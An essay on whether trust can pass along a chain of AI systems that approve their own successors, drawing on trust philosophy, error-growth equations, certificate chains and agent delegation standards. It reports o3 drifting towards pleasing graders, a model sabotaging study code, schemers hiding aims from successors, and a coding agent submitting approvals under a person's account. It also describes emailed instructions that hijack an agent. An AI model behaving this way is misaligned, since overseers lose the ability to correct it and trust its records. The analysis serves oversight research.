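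The o3 results show that honesty can become more conditional as training continues, and a chain involves a great deal of training. They do not show that a finished model would lie about its successor, because the versions tested had no safety training and nobody asked them to report on another AI. An AI may also interfere with the checks. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat in Anthropic's real coding environments later attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study.

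### Getting far enough in time

Small steps make each judgement easier. If a successor does only slightly longer or harder tasks than the ones its predecessor tested it on, Clymer sees little reason for its behaviour to change much, unless it was faking. But a chain of small steps may not go far. If each advisor can vouch for a gain only half as large as the previous one, the gains might be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total would never exceed 20, however long the chain. Premise 4 therefore also requires that the steps not shrink too fast.

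Small steps may not be available either. Greenblatt worries that an AI fit to take over the work might need to match top human experts at learning from limited experience. Such an AI could train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, so it might quickly become much more capable than people. He guesses that the job does not require this ability, but he isn't confident. If it does, the step after the first trustworthy AI could be enormous.

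For premise 5, the evidence from AI companies is mixed. In October 2026, Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development, and people were still involved even where AI had automated some of the work. That suggests there is still time to prepare the first AI. But Claude's share of the research at Anthropic had been growing fast, so there may not be much time left.

Once the chain is running, the AIs have to keep their successors trustworthy while making them more capable. Greenblatt compares the extra safety work to a tax. If each step takes a month of capability work and another month of safety work, ten steps take 20 months, while a competitor that skips the safety work finishes in ten. He thinks the tax could be negligible or several times the capability work. He expects it to fall eventually, because safety work depends more on thinking and less on computing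 power, and AIs will make thinking plentiful. However, the AIs may not know how much safety work is enough, because trustworthiness is hard to measure.

### Basins

As stated, premises 1 to 3 are very demanding, since one mistake anywhere can ruin everything above it. Christiano answers that an AI can be somewhat wrong about what people want and still help make its successors better. He calls such an AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts people's corrections and also actively helps them find and correct their own mistakes.

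Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their preferences. If such an agent were the lower advisor and cared slightly too much about cheap water, it would build a middle advisor that did too, and the error would persist or grow. A corrigible advisor would instead want its successor to share the engineer's preferences. It might underrate the danger of lead, but it would know that she wanted such errors found, so it would help her look for them and try to keep them out of the middle advisor.

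Christiano describes corrigible AIs as being in a broad basin of attraction. Anything that starts inside the basin tends to move towards the bottom, so people only have to get close enough. He compares a chain of these AIs to a person walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

He accepts that some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin, so developers would have to build AIs whose likely errors are harmless. He also grants that corrigibility learned through training may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that his argument is not formal.

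Yudkowsky's objection is that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would affect how the AI reasons, and would not be a principle that it examines. That may be true of some AIs, but it is not enough to keep a chain corrigible. The AI also has to notice when its own corrigibility is slipping and still want to correct it. By late in a single training run, o3 had moved towards pleasing graders, and nothing in that run corrected the change.

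Greenblatt's "basin of good deference" is wider, because an obedient AI can still make a catastrophic mistake, such as building a smarter AI too soon. An AI is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure the AIs it creates are more so. It need not have every quality at once. For example, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later AI was good enough at them.

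Greenblatt's figure of more than 90%, which he gives with a question mark, applies only once the AIs have had a good start and some lead time, and it leaves scheming aside. So it is not his estimate of the overall chance that handing over to AIs will go well. If the chance of a good start were 50%, for instance, a 90% chance of success afterwards would make the overall chance 45%.

Greenblatt says it is unclear "whether this is real", although he feels pretty confident that something like the basin exists. He finds it more plausible that the basin is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist. If there is no such basin, Redwood Research's plan would let AIs take over other tasks but not the job of making further deference safe. People would then need another approach, such as a pause of several decades for human research.

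### When errors shrink and when they grow

A simple equation shows what a basin would have to do. Let e(n) be the misalignment of the nth AI in the chain, measured as the share of its decisions that go against what people would want. Then

e(n+1) = a × e(n) + b

Here a is how much of an AI's misalignment reappears in its successor, and b is the new misalignment that each step adds. In the table, the first AI's misalignment and b are both 1%.

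| Value of a | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | Settles near 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.9% | Settles near 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 11% | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 2.2% | 9.9% | 32% | Grows faster and faster |

When a is below 1, misalignment settles at b/(1 − a), whatever its starting level. With a at 0.5 and b at 1%, a first AI at 10% would have successors at 6%, 4% and 3%, and the chain would end up near 2%. When a is above 1, misalignment eventually grows out of control, and even a nearly perfect first AI only delays this.

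Several things could reduce *a*. An AI might find faults it had inherited and keep them out of its successor, as Christiano hopes. The engineer could also review a sample of decisions herself, giving the successor fresh evidence of what people want so that it did not learn only from its predecessor. More time for each step would help with both.

On the other hand, a more capable successor may be better at exploiting the same gap in its instructions, which makes *a* larger. If the successor trains on its predecessor's answers and reasoning, it may also pick up values that nobody meant to pass on. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites evidence that goals and values can pass between models through written reasoning, even after people have tried to filter some of them out. Training can also add new faults, and the reward-seeking that grew in o3 would count towards *b*.

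The equation also shows a drawback of small steps. Suppose a is 1 and developers halve the size of each step, so the chain needs 20 steps instead of ten. If b stays at 1%, the last AI ends up at 21% instead of 11%. Smaller steps help only if they reduce a or cut b by more than half.

A real basin would have an edge, so the value of a would depend on how misaligned the AI already is. Suppose a is 0.5 while misalignment is below 10%, but 1.2 above that, because a badly misaligned AI is no longer trying to fix anything. A chain that starts at 8% improves to 5% after one step and keeps improving. A chain that starts at 12% worsens to 15.4% and then 19.5%. Even a chain that had settled at 2% would cross the 10% threshold if one bad training run added an extra nine points.

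Gradual repair of this kind doesn't work for scheming, because a schemer would try to preserve its aims in its successor and hide them better. Suppose the first AI has a 1% chance of being a schemer, each honest AI has a 1% chance of approving one by mistake, and every schemer makes sure that its successor is another. After ten steps, the top AI has about a 10% chance of being a schemer, and that chance approaches 100% as the chain gets longer. Honest AIs further down could still raise an alarm if they kept checking the top AI, but a chain that relies only on each AI's approval of the next cannot recover from a schemer.

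## Is trust transitive?

Trust is not transitive in general, but it can pass along a chain under certain conditions. A relation is transitive if it holds from A to C whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C. For example, "taller than" is transitive, but "is a friend of" isn't. If trust were transitive, the engineer could test the lower advisor and, if it proved trustworthy, trust everything above it, because each AI trusts the next.

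### Trusted to do what?

"A trusts B" leaves out what A trusts B to do. Many philosophers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Hieronymi writes of one person trusting another to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Annette Baier's 1986 version is that A trusts B with something A values. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) quotes examples from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust one friend to repay $10 but not $10,000, and another to repay $10,000 but not to look after a baby.

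The philosopher Karen Jones objects that treating trust as a three-place relation (A trusts B to do X) leaves out a more basic kind of trust, which terror often undermines. Her objection seems right for someone who is afraid to leave the house, but an engineer deciding whether to act on advice about lead has to ask what she is trusting the advisor to do.

The case for transitivity looks much weaker once we fill in the third place, which is what each party is trusted to do. Suppose Alice trusts her doctor to treat her, and he trusts a surgeon to operate on knees. He may be a good doctor but a poor judge of surgeons, he may own a share of the surgeon's clinic, or he may admire the surgeon for operating quickly when Alice cares only about walking without pain. In the water example, the middle advisor may know chemistry but be bad at judging other AIs, or it may trust the upper advisor mainly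 because its plans are cheap.

Trusting somebody's work is different from trusting their recommendations. Computer scientists call the first functional trust and the second referral trust. If Alice trusts her doctor to recommend surgeons, and he recommends one, she has a reason to trust that surgeon with her knee. The doctor's own skill at treating patients gives her much less reason to.

A longer chain demands more of the first advisor. The engineer needs the lower advisor to choose a middle advisor that is good at choosing an upper advisor that understands water chemistry. She would learn little about this ability by testing the lower advisor's own knowledge of chemistry. She would learn more from a record of its past recommendations, but the first AI in a new chain doesn't have one.

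### Trust without consent

The best-known argument against transitivity comes from computer security, where a program often has to accept messages from another program it cannot inspect. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) pointed out that if trust were transitive, B could add to the list of parties A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A knowing. They called this "unintensional transitivity" and argued that nobody has to accept it, because the supposed proofs of it depend on implausible assumptions.

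Christianson later worked through one of these proofs. By his definition, Alice trusts Bob about a claim if she would believe it on hearing him make it. Suppose that Alice trusts Bob, knows that Bob trusts Carol, and hears Carol say something. Alice reasons that Bob would believe Carol if he knew what Carol had said. Bob is competent, so Alice should believe whatever he would believe, and she therefore believes Carol. Oddly, the argument doesn't assume that Bob is honest, so it would work just as well if he were a liar.

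Even if Bob is right to trust Carol, Alice may be misled if she trusts her too, because Carol's words can mean something different to Alice than to Bob. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a spare copy of Bob's secret key. While Bob is offline, she faces a fatal shutdown and asks Alice to tell him that his key is a certain number. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice takes it literally and ends up with a false belief about Bob's key, although Bob was right to trust Carol and has told Alice nothing.

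AI advisors could cause the same problem without a secret code. Suppose the upper advisor reports that chloramine is safe under standard conditions. The middle advisor knows from long experience that "standard conditions" excludes districts with lead pipes, but the engineer thinks the report covers the whole city. The engineer therefore lacks the middle advisor's good reason to trust such reports.

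Carol may also treat Alice and Bob differently. In another of Christianson's examples, Carol services Bob's car very well because she wants to go out with him. Bob honestly recommends her garage to Alice, but Alice gets worse service when she goes there. An AI might similarly behave better towards an advisor that could catch it misbehaving than towards an engineer who couldn't.

Reliance, unlike trust, is transitive. If Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, even if she has never heard of Carol. When the engineer acts on a recommendation that has come down a chain of mentors, she relies on every AI it depended on, but she may have good evidence about only the lowest one.

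Alfano, in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, suggests that trust, when it functions as it ought to, is both transitive and symmetric (if A trusts B, then B trusts A). That may describe a group of good friends, but it doesn't help the engineer, because she is trying to find out whether the trust in her chain does function that way. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Trust and Transitivity*, find that different interpretations of trust lead to different accounts of its transitivity, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

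### How much belief is left

Trust also comes in degrees, and a common way to calculate how it weakens along a chain is the discounting rule in Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001). The paper describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the numbers come from r good experiences and s bad ones, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Eighteen good experiences and no bad ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1.

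Now suppose B advises A about some claim. Let t be A's belief that B is knowledgeable and truthful, and let b and d be B's belief and disbelief in the claim. A's opinion after hearing B is then:

belief = t × b

disbelief = t × d

uncertainty = 1 − t × (b + d)

In the water example, suppose the upper advisor has a belief of 0.9 that the switch to chloramine is safe, and the remaining 0.1 is uncertainty. The engineer and the other two advisors each have a belief of 0.9 in the next advisor up and know nothing else about chloramine. This makes four links at 0.9, counting the upper advisor's own opinion. The last column gives the number of good experiences that would justify each opinion.

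| Whose opinion of the switch | Belief that it is safe | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent good experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper advisor | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 18 |
| Middle advisor | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 8.5 |
| Lower advisor | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 5.4 |
| Engineer | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 3.8 |

The engineer's remaining 0.34 is uncertainty, so she has no evidence that the switch is dangerous, only weaker evidence that it is safe. That gives her a reason to try the switch in one street first, whereas 0.34 disbelief would give her a reason to reject it.

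The rule treats a distrusted advisor as uninformative. If a judge is sure that a witness is unreliable, his testimony leaves her completely uncertain. That makes sense if he is incompetent, but if he always lied, she could learn something by believing the opposite of what he said. An AI that tells the truth until lying benefits it is neither incompetent nor a consistent liar.

The figure of 0.66 comes from a sensible convention, not a measurement. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, acknowledge that no benchmark exists for comparing discounting rules, and call the efficacy of long chains of trust "debatable". The rule also assumes that the advisors' opinions are independent, which is doubtful for AIs that helped train one another.

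A later version of the rule gives more weight to advisors A knows little about. It multiplies A's uncertainty about B by a base rate, which is how trustworthy A would expect such an advisor to be before learning anything about it, and adds the result to t. In an example from Jøsang and colleagues, A's belief in B is 0.2 and her uncertainty is 0.4, so a base rate of 0.75 raises the weight of B's advice to 0.5. That is reasonable for a stranger in a town known for its honesty. But nobody has a reliable base rate for a new kind of AI, so the older rule seems safer for a chain of mentors.

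### Hearsay and printed history

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argued that a credible eyewitness provides good evidence, but that the testimony gets weaker each time one person passes it on to another. He cited a rule of English courts, which accepted a certified copy of a record as evidence but not a copy of the copy. In 1699 the mathematician John Craig tried to calculate how fast testimony weakens, and concluded that the evidence for the life of Christ would run out in the year 3150.

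David Hume thought that something must be wrong with such arguments. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he observed that ancient history reaches us through an enormous number of copies, yet it would be absurd for people in the distant future to doubt that Julius Caesar existed just because the books had been reprinted more times. He argued that the links are all of the same kind, since each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so once we accept one we have no reason to doubt the rest.

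This looks wrong as arithmetic, because small independent risks of error add up over a thousand copyings, just as small risks of catastrophe do over an agent's thousand decisions. But Hume has a better case if our doubt is about copying in general. Suppose there is a 90% chance that copyists almost never make serious mistakes, and a 10% chance that their work is worthless. A thousand copyings then deserve nearly as much trust as one, because the same doubt applies to all of them and counts only once. Printing also lets readers compare many copies with one another and with older ones, an advantage that Hume's explanation leaves out.

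Locke is right about a rumour passed along a single line of people, each of whom might misremember it, and Hume is right about a well-preserved book. Under succession, a chain of AIs could resemble either. It is like the rumour if each AI learns what people want only from its predecessor and developers delete the older systems. It is more like the book if every AI also gets the engineer's original decisions and developers keep the older AIs for comparison. Even then, the shared doubt about the method for approving successors remains. If there is a 10% chance that the method doesn't work at all, there is a 10% chance that none of the approvals in the chain gives any reason to trust a successor.

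### Deferring to an authority's authority

Deference raises a similar question. If the engineer should defer to the lower advisor about something, and the lower advisor should defer to the middle one, should the engineer also defer to the middle one?

Preemptionism, the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, gives one reason to think trust is transitive. The usual argument for it, set out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), is that if an authority is reliably right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement will probably make you less accurate. This argument seems to extend to chains because "more accurate than" is transitive. If the middle advisor is more accurate than the lower one, and the lower one is more accurate than the engineer, then the middle one is more accurate than the engineer.

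But that holds only if all three are answering the same questions. Suppose the engineer should defer to the lower advisor about corrosion, because it is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, and the lower advisor should defer to the middle one about disinfectants. The middle advisor might still be right about corrosion only 60% of the time, in which case the engineer should trust her own judgement about corrosion over the middle advisor's.

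The engineer also needs a reason to believe that the middle advisor is an authority. Lange adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, on which someone is an authority for you only if you correctly believe that they are able and prepared to help you with your questions. The lower advisor could correctly believe this about the middle advisor while the engineer has no idea whether it is true.

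Full deference also makes a chain less informative than it looks. If each advisor adopts the view of the one above it, all three will tell the engineer that chloramine is safe. She may think that three advisors agree, when she has only the top advisor's opinion.

Lange argues for treating an AI's verdict as a weighty reason to consider alongside your own. You would normally defer, but you would withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

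- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- You have a reason of your own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The last condition is especially useful in a chain. Suppose the engineer remembers that a flood destroyed the pipe records for one district. Under preemptionism, she should set this aside once the advisors have given their verdict, whereas on Lange's view she should tell them about the flood and ask for a new assessment.

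The other conditions are harder for her to apply. Without asking the middle advisor, she may not know where people have validated the upper advisor or be able to recognise its repeated errors. If she does ask, she is deferring to the middle advisor about whether to defer to the upper one. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his standard, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close because they have gone through rigorous clinical validation. It would be much harder for an AI that judges other AIs on unfamiliar questions to qualify.

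### When trust does pass along

If A trusts B and B trusts C to do X, A has good reason to trust C to do X when:

1. A has good reason to trust B's recommendations about X.
2. C would do X as well for A as for B, and A understands what C says as B does.
3. B trusts C on grounds that A would accept.
4. A knows that she would be depending on C, and agrees to it.
5. The doubts that each link adds leave enough trust for the decision at hand.

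In a longer chain, these conditions have to hold at every link. Developers could arrange some of them by requiring each advisor to state its grounds for trusting the next one and by showing the engineer which AIs contributed to a recommendation. Security systems use signed certificates for some of this. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires evidence that an AI is good at judging AIs more capable than itself. Whether the fifth is met depends on the stakes. A belief of 0.66 may be enough for flushing a water main, but not for changing a whole city's disinfectant.

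Sometimes A does not need to trust C. Christianson regards trust as a substitute for knowledge, and knowledge is easier to pass on than trust. If Alice knows that Bob knows something, she knows it too. Wyeth and Demski's protocol similarly avoids the need for trust, because the principal acts only on advice she can check.

Guarantees can also replace trust. Christianson mentions a scheme in which each party underwrites the next, which makes a form of trust transitive. If Bob promises to pay for any damage Carol does to Alice's car, Alice only needs to trust Bob to pay. This works for losses that money can compensate for, so it might cover a burst pipe but would not cover lead poisoning.

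## What do certificates, webs of trust and delegated credentials teach?

Certificates, webs of trust and delegated credentials have passed trust or permission between computers for decades. They show that a chain can reliably carry proof of who approved what, but they are little help in judging whether an approval was wise. Chains of AI mentors have no such history, so their designers can learn from how these older security systems failed.

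Certificates and webs of trust both depend on digital signatures. A signer creates a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which she gives to everyone. Only the private key can produce her signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check it. The hard part is knowing who owns a public key, because an impostor can create one and claim that it belongs to a water company.

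### Certificate chains

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a website's address. Organisations called certificate authorities check these claims and sign the certificates. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust and include those authorities' own certificates, called roots, in the browser.

A certificate authority keeps its root's private key locked away and uses it rarely, to sign an intermediate certificate. The intermediate's key then signs certificates for websites. When somebody visits the water company's site, the site sends its own certificate and the intermediate one, and the browser looks for a path from them to a root it already has.

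Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out the standard way to validate such a path. In simplified form, the browser checks that:

- the key in each certificate matches the signature on the certificate below it;
- every certificate is in date, and nobody has revoked it;
- every certificate that vouches for another has a mark allowing it to do so;
- the chain respects any limits on its length and on the names it may cover;
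- no certificate contains a restriction marked "critical" that the browser doesn't understand;
- the name in the last certificate is the address the person wanted.

Browsers must check that a certificate used to vouch for others carries the mark that allows it to do so. In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike found that Internet Explorer did not check for this mark. Anyone with an ordinary certificate for their own website could use it to sign a false certificate for a bank, and the browser would accept the false certificate because every signature was correct.

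A length limit sets how many further intermediates may follow in the chain. An intermediate with a limit of zero can sign certificates for websites but cannot create another intermediate. A name limit might restrict an intermediate to vouching for one university's addresses. Public authorities seldom use name limits, so most can vouch for any site.

To revoke a certificate, the authority adds its serial number to a signed list, or marks it as cancelled in an online service that browsers can check. Many browsers accept the certificate if the service doesn't respond, so an attacker who controls the network can block the query. Partly for this reason, the industry has been shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum for a website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and should fall to 47 by 2029.

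### How DigiNotar failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated its collapse for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip* (2012). An intruder broke into the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate secure device, and staff had to activate them with smartcards. But some servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, so their keys were already active and the intruder could use them.

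DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, they found a mismatch. The company revoked the false certificates it could find, and by the end of July its staff thought they had contained the break-in. But they had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which an attacker used for weeks to impersonate Google and probably to read people's email. The victims' connections came from about 298,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

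DigiNotar's own checks did not find this certificate. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had an extra check for Google's own sites. Other browsers would have accepted the certificate because it led back to a trusted root, and the standard checks don't cover whether Google had asked DigiNotar for it.

The intruder had controlled all eight signing servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers and the intruder had tampered with them. The logs could therefore provide some evidence of a break-in but no evidence that one had not happened.

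Nobody can revoke a certificate without knowing it exists. DigiNotar therefore changed its online service on 1 September to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones. This still left some doubt, since the intruder might have made a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a real one. The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar two days later, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

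### Public logs

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency to make false certificates easier to find. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these promises. An attacker can still trick an authority into issuing a false certificate, but Chrome won't accept it unless it has been submitted to the public logs, where others can find it.

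A log's operator regularly signs a short fingerprint computed from all the entries. Changing or removing an old entry would change the fingerprint, and a short proof lets anyone confirm that today's log still contains every entry from yesterday's. This makes it very hard for an operator to tamper with old entries without getting caught.

The logs let website owners find mistakes that an authority has missed or hidden. In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, apparently as an internal test. But the logs help only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates appeared in the logs, but Cloudflare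 did not learn of them until September 2025. Cloudflare runs a log-monitoring service itself and admitted that its alerts had not been working properly.

### Webs of trust

PGP, an encryption program released in 1991, does not need certificate authorities. Its users sign one another's keys, and each user decides whose signatures to rely on. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains that PGP separates two judgements. Validity is how sure you are that a key belongs to the person named on it. Trust is how far you rely on that person to vouch for other people's keys. If the engineer is certain which key is her brother's but knows that he signs anything his friends send him, she should treat his key as valid but give it no trust.

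GnuPG, a free program that does the same job, accepts a key as valid if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it. By default, it follows a chain for at most five steps, according to Sequoia PGP's *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option*. Users can change all these numbers.

A GnuPG test script, in a copy that DragonFly BSD publishes, shows how the rules combine. Alice fully trusts Bobby to vouch for others, so his signatures convince her that she has the right keys for Carol, David and Frank. Those three have signed Grace's key, but Alice hasn't decided whether to trust them to vouch for others, so the validity of Grace's key is unknown. She gives Carol and David marginal trust, which still isn't enough. When she gives Frank marginal trust too, Grace's key becomes fully valid. If she then reduces the maximum chain length to two, Grace's key is one step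 too far away and loses its validity.

Alice herself had to choose Carol, David and Frank to vouch for other people's keys. Bobby's ordinary signature could confirm which keys belonged to them, but it could not make her rely on their judgement. She therefore kept the right to consent that Christianson and Harbison defended. Certificate chains don't offer this right, because a root can authorise an intermediate to vouch for websites without consulting the people who will rely on that intermediate.

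The limit of five steps has no deep justification. In *disjunct paths*, a 2005 mailing-list discussion, the GnuPG developer David Shaw said that one step away is easy, but further out "you just don't know the people any longer". The engineer similarly doesn't know the upper advisor and, unlike with people, she can't get to know it by going to more meetings.

Few people ever used the web of trust as its designers intended. The Linux kernel's guide for maintainers, in a copy hosted by Ac6, says that very few people understand how it works. The software added to the confusion. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) says that PGP and GnuPG follow different rules and that neither program's rules are documented. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* advises beginners to start with one or two friends and warns that they may have trouble validating keys from anyone outside that group. Checking identities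 in person and rating how reliably each person vouches for others is a lot of work for an occasional private email.

The web of trust was also open to sabotage. Public key servers let anybody attach a signature to anybody else's key, and in 2019 attackers added about 150,000 junk signatures to the keys of two well-known developers. Importing one of those keys could make GnuPG unusable. GnuPG's developers then made it ignore other people's signatures on keys from such servers by default, so the web lost many of the signatures it relied on.

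The kernel guide describes an alternative called trust on first use. The program accepts the first key it sees for somebody and warns the user if the key later changes. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't protect against an impostor who was there from the start.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Certificates and PGP help establish who somebody is, while delegated credentials establish what somebody may do. These credentials are usually tokens, pieces of data that a program presents to a service, much as a hotel guest uses a key card to open certain doors.

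Google researchers introduced a kind of token called a macaroon in 2014. Suppose the plant's control system gives the water AI a macaroon that permits changes to chlorine levels. The token contains a description of the permission and a tag, which the control system has computed from that description and a secret number. The water AI wants a helper program to adjust the chlorine in one district this week:

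1. The water AI adds "district 4 only" to the token and uses the old tag to compute a new one.
2. It adds "until Friday" and computes another tag in the same way.
3. It gives the helper the full text but only the latest tag.
4. The helper presents the token, and the control system starts from its secret number, recomputes every tag in order and checks that the request obeys both restrictions.

The helper could add a further restriction and pass the token on, but it can't remove one, because it can't feasibly compute an earlier tag from a later one. So however many programs pass the token along, none gets more power over the chlorine than the water AI had. The main weakness is that anyone who steals a macaroon can normally use it, within its restrictions.

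### Acting for somebody else

A macaroon doesn't have to show who is using it. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard, lets programs record this by exchanging tokens. The water AI sends a server the engineer's token along with its own and gets back a new token that names the engineer as the person being served and the water AI as the current actor. If the water AI hands the job to a helper, another exchange makes the helper the current actor and can list the water AI as an earlier one, so the final token can contain the whole chain.

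However, under the standard, services are supposed to decide whether to allow a request based only on the person served and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are listed for information. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer, so the service can't detect that a program is acting for her.

Permissions need to stay attached to the right party because of what the programmer Norm Hardy called the confused deputy problem. In 1988 he described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer shared by paying customers. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it stored usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler used its own permission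 to overwrite the company's billing records.

Hardy's remedy was to make customers supply their own permission to write to a file along with its name. The compiler would then have used the customer's permission when writing to that file, and the attempt would have failed.

AI agents are especially easy to confuse in this way, because they read text from many sources and may follow instructions in any of it. If a supplier emails the water AI an instruction to double the dose of a chemical and the AI does so, the supplier has used the city's authority. An upper advisor in a chain could do the same. Even without access to the pumps, it could control them by persuading a lower advisor that has access.

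### Credentials for AI agents

In January 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending websites' existing login standards to AI agents. The user and the agent would each have an identifying token, and a separate delegation token would record what the user allows the agent to do. Users could describe the limits in ordinary language, and software would turn them into precise, auditable rules.

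Standards bodies have been working on the same problem. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains one of those login standards, argued that agents should have their own identities instead of impersonating their users, and it treated delegation between agents as largely unsolved. Under a 2025 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the user would approve a named agent and the token would record both of them. In February 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

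The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools, already forbids a tool's server from accepting a token meant for another service. This rule blocks one way of creating a confused deputy.

Good credentials don't help if the approval behind them is not real. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) compares three set-ups that companies might all describe as requiring human approval. In the first, a person gets a message with buttons, but no work waits for the answer. In the second, the program making the request fills in a box to confirm that a person approved it. In the third, the agent stops before it acts and resumes after an identified person has decided. Bertram counts only the third as real approval.

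A record of approval can easily mislead about who made the decision. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes an audit by Adam Manji, the technical lead at a startup called Bashi AI. The company's rules required a second person to approve certain code changes. Manji found that a coding agent had submitted all 86 of the approvals his account had given to his engineers' changes. Of the 263 changes under the rule, 71 (27%) had no approval besides the one the agent submitted. GitHub, which stored the code, recorded all 86 approvals as Manji's. He had kept no note of which ones he had decided himself and which he had left to the agent, so even he couldn't tell them apart later.

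Those approvals may have been good, since AI reviewers can be better than inattentive people at spotting dangerous actions. But anyone reading the record would think a person had checked the code. GitHub prevents its own agent from approving changes this way, but it can't apply the same rule to another company's agent using a person's login. Pipeline Mag recommends giving agents separate accounts and preventing them from changing the settings that enforce approval.

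### Approvals at second hand

An agent may also tell another agent that a person has approved something. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers this in its rules on authority. When one copy of Claude directs others, its instructions have the authority of a user or an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude). The directing copy should treat any instructions the others send back as information rather than as commands. Operators also can't give users more permission than they have themselves.

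The version on Anthropic's website applies this to approvals. If an agent without the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. Authority to approve also cannot grow as it passes down a chain.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives no authority by default to quoted text or tool outputs. Under that rule, a tool's message that the engineer has approved chloramine would be evidence for the agent to weigh. It would count as approval only if someone with authority had already told the agent to accept such messages.

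Anthropic says that if a user pastes in a message that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary if the message asks for safer behaviour, which is a sensible exception because it would agree to that if the user asked. In a chain of mentors, any advisor could similarly be allowed to relay "stop", while "go ahead" would need proof that it came from the engineer. A false "stop" would still do harm in an emergency, such as when a contaminated reservoir needs immediate treatment.

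These documents guide how developers train their models, but a model may not follow them. For a decision as serious as changing a city's disinfectant, it would be safer if the control system required the engineer's own signature, whatever the AIs believed about her wishes.

### Designing a chain of mentors

Designers could give each advisor separate permissions for doing the work and for approving other AIs, as certificates do. Suppose the engineer lets the lower advisor approve successors, with a length limit of one. The lower advisor can approve the middle advisor and let it approve others. The middle advisor can then approve the upper advisor to give advice, but the upper advisor can't approve any other AI. Anyone who wants a longer chain has to go back to the engineer. UpSquad (2026) plans similar controls for software that lets people delegate approvals to colleagues, with a maximum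 chain length, an expiry date and a check that the new approver has the necessary clearance.

Better still, the engineer could choose every approver herself, as GnuPG users do. The work that discouraged people from using the web of trust would be manageable with three advisors, although she would still have trouble judging those higher in the chain. If she asks several advisors to vouch for a system, she should also check whether they are independent. GnuPG would count three marginally trusted keys as three separate endorsements even if one person owned them all, and three advisors built on one model could raise the same problem.

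DigiNotar's logs and Bashi AI's approval settings are good reasons to keep a chain's records and rules where none of its AIs can change them. If the log could be added to but not edited, the engineer could search it for approvals in her name that she never gave. Google caught Symantec this way because it knew which certificates it had requested. The engineer has no list of correct answers about water chemistry, so a log would help her find forged approvals but not bad advice.

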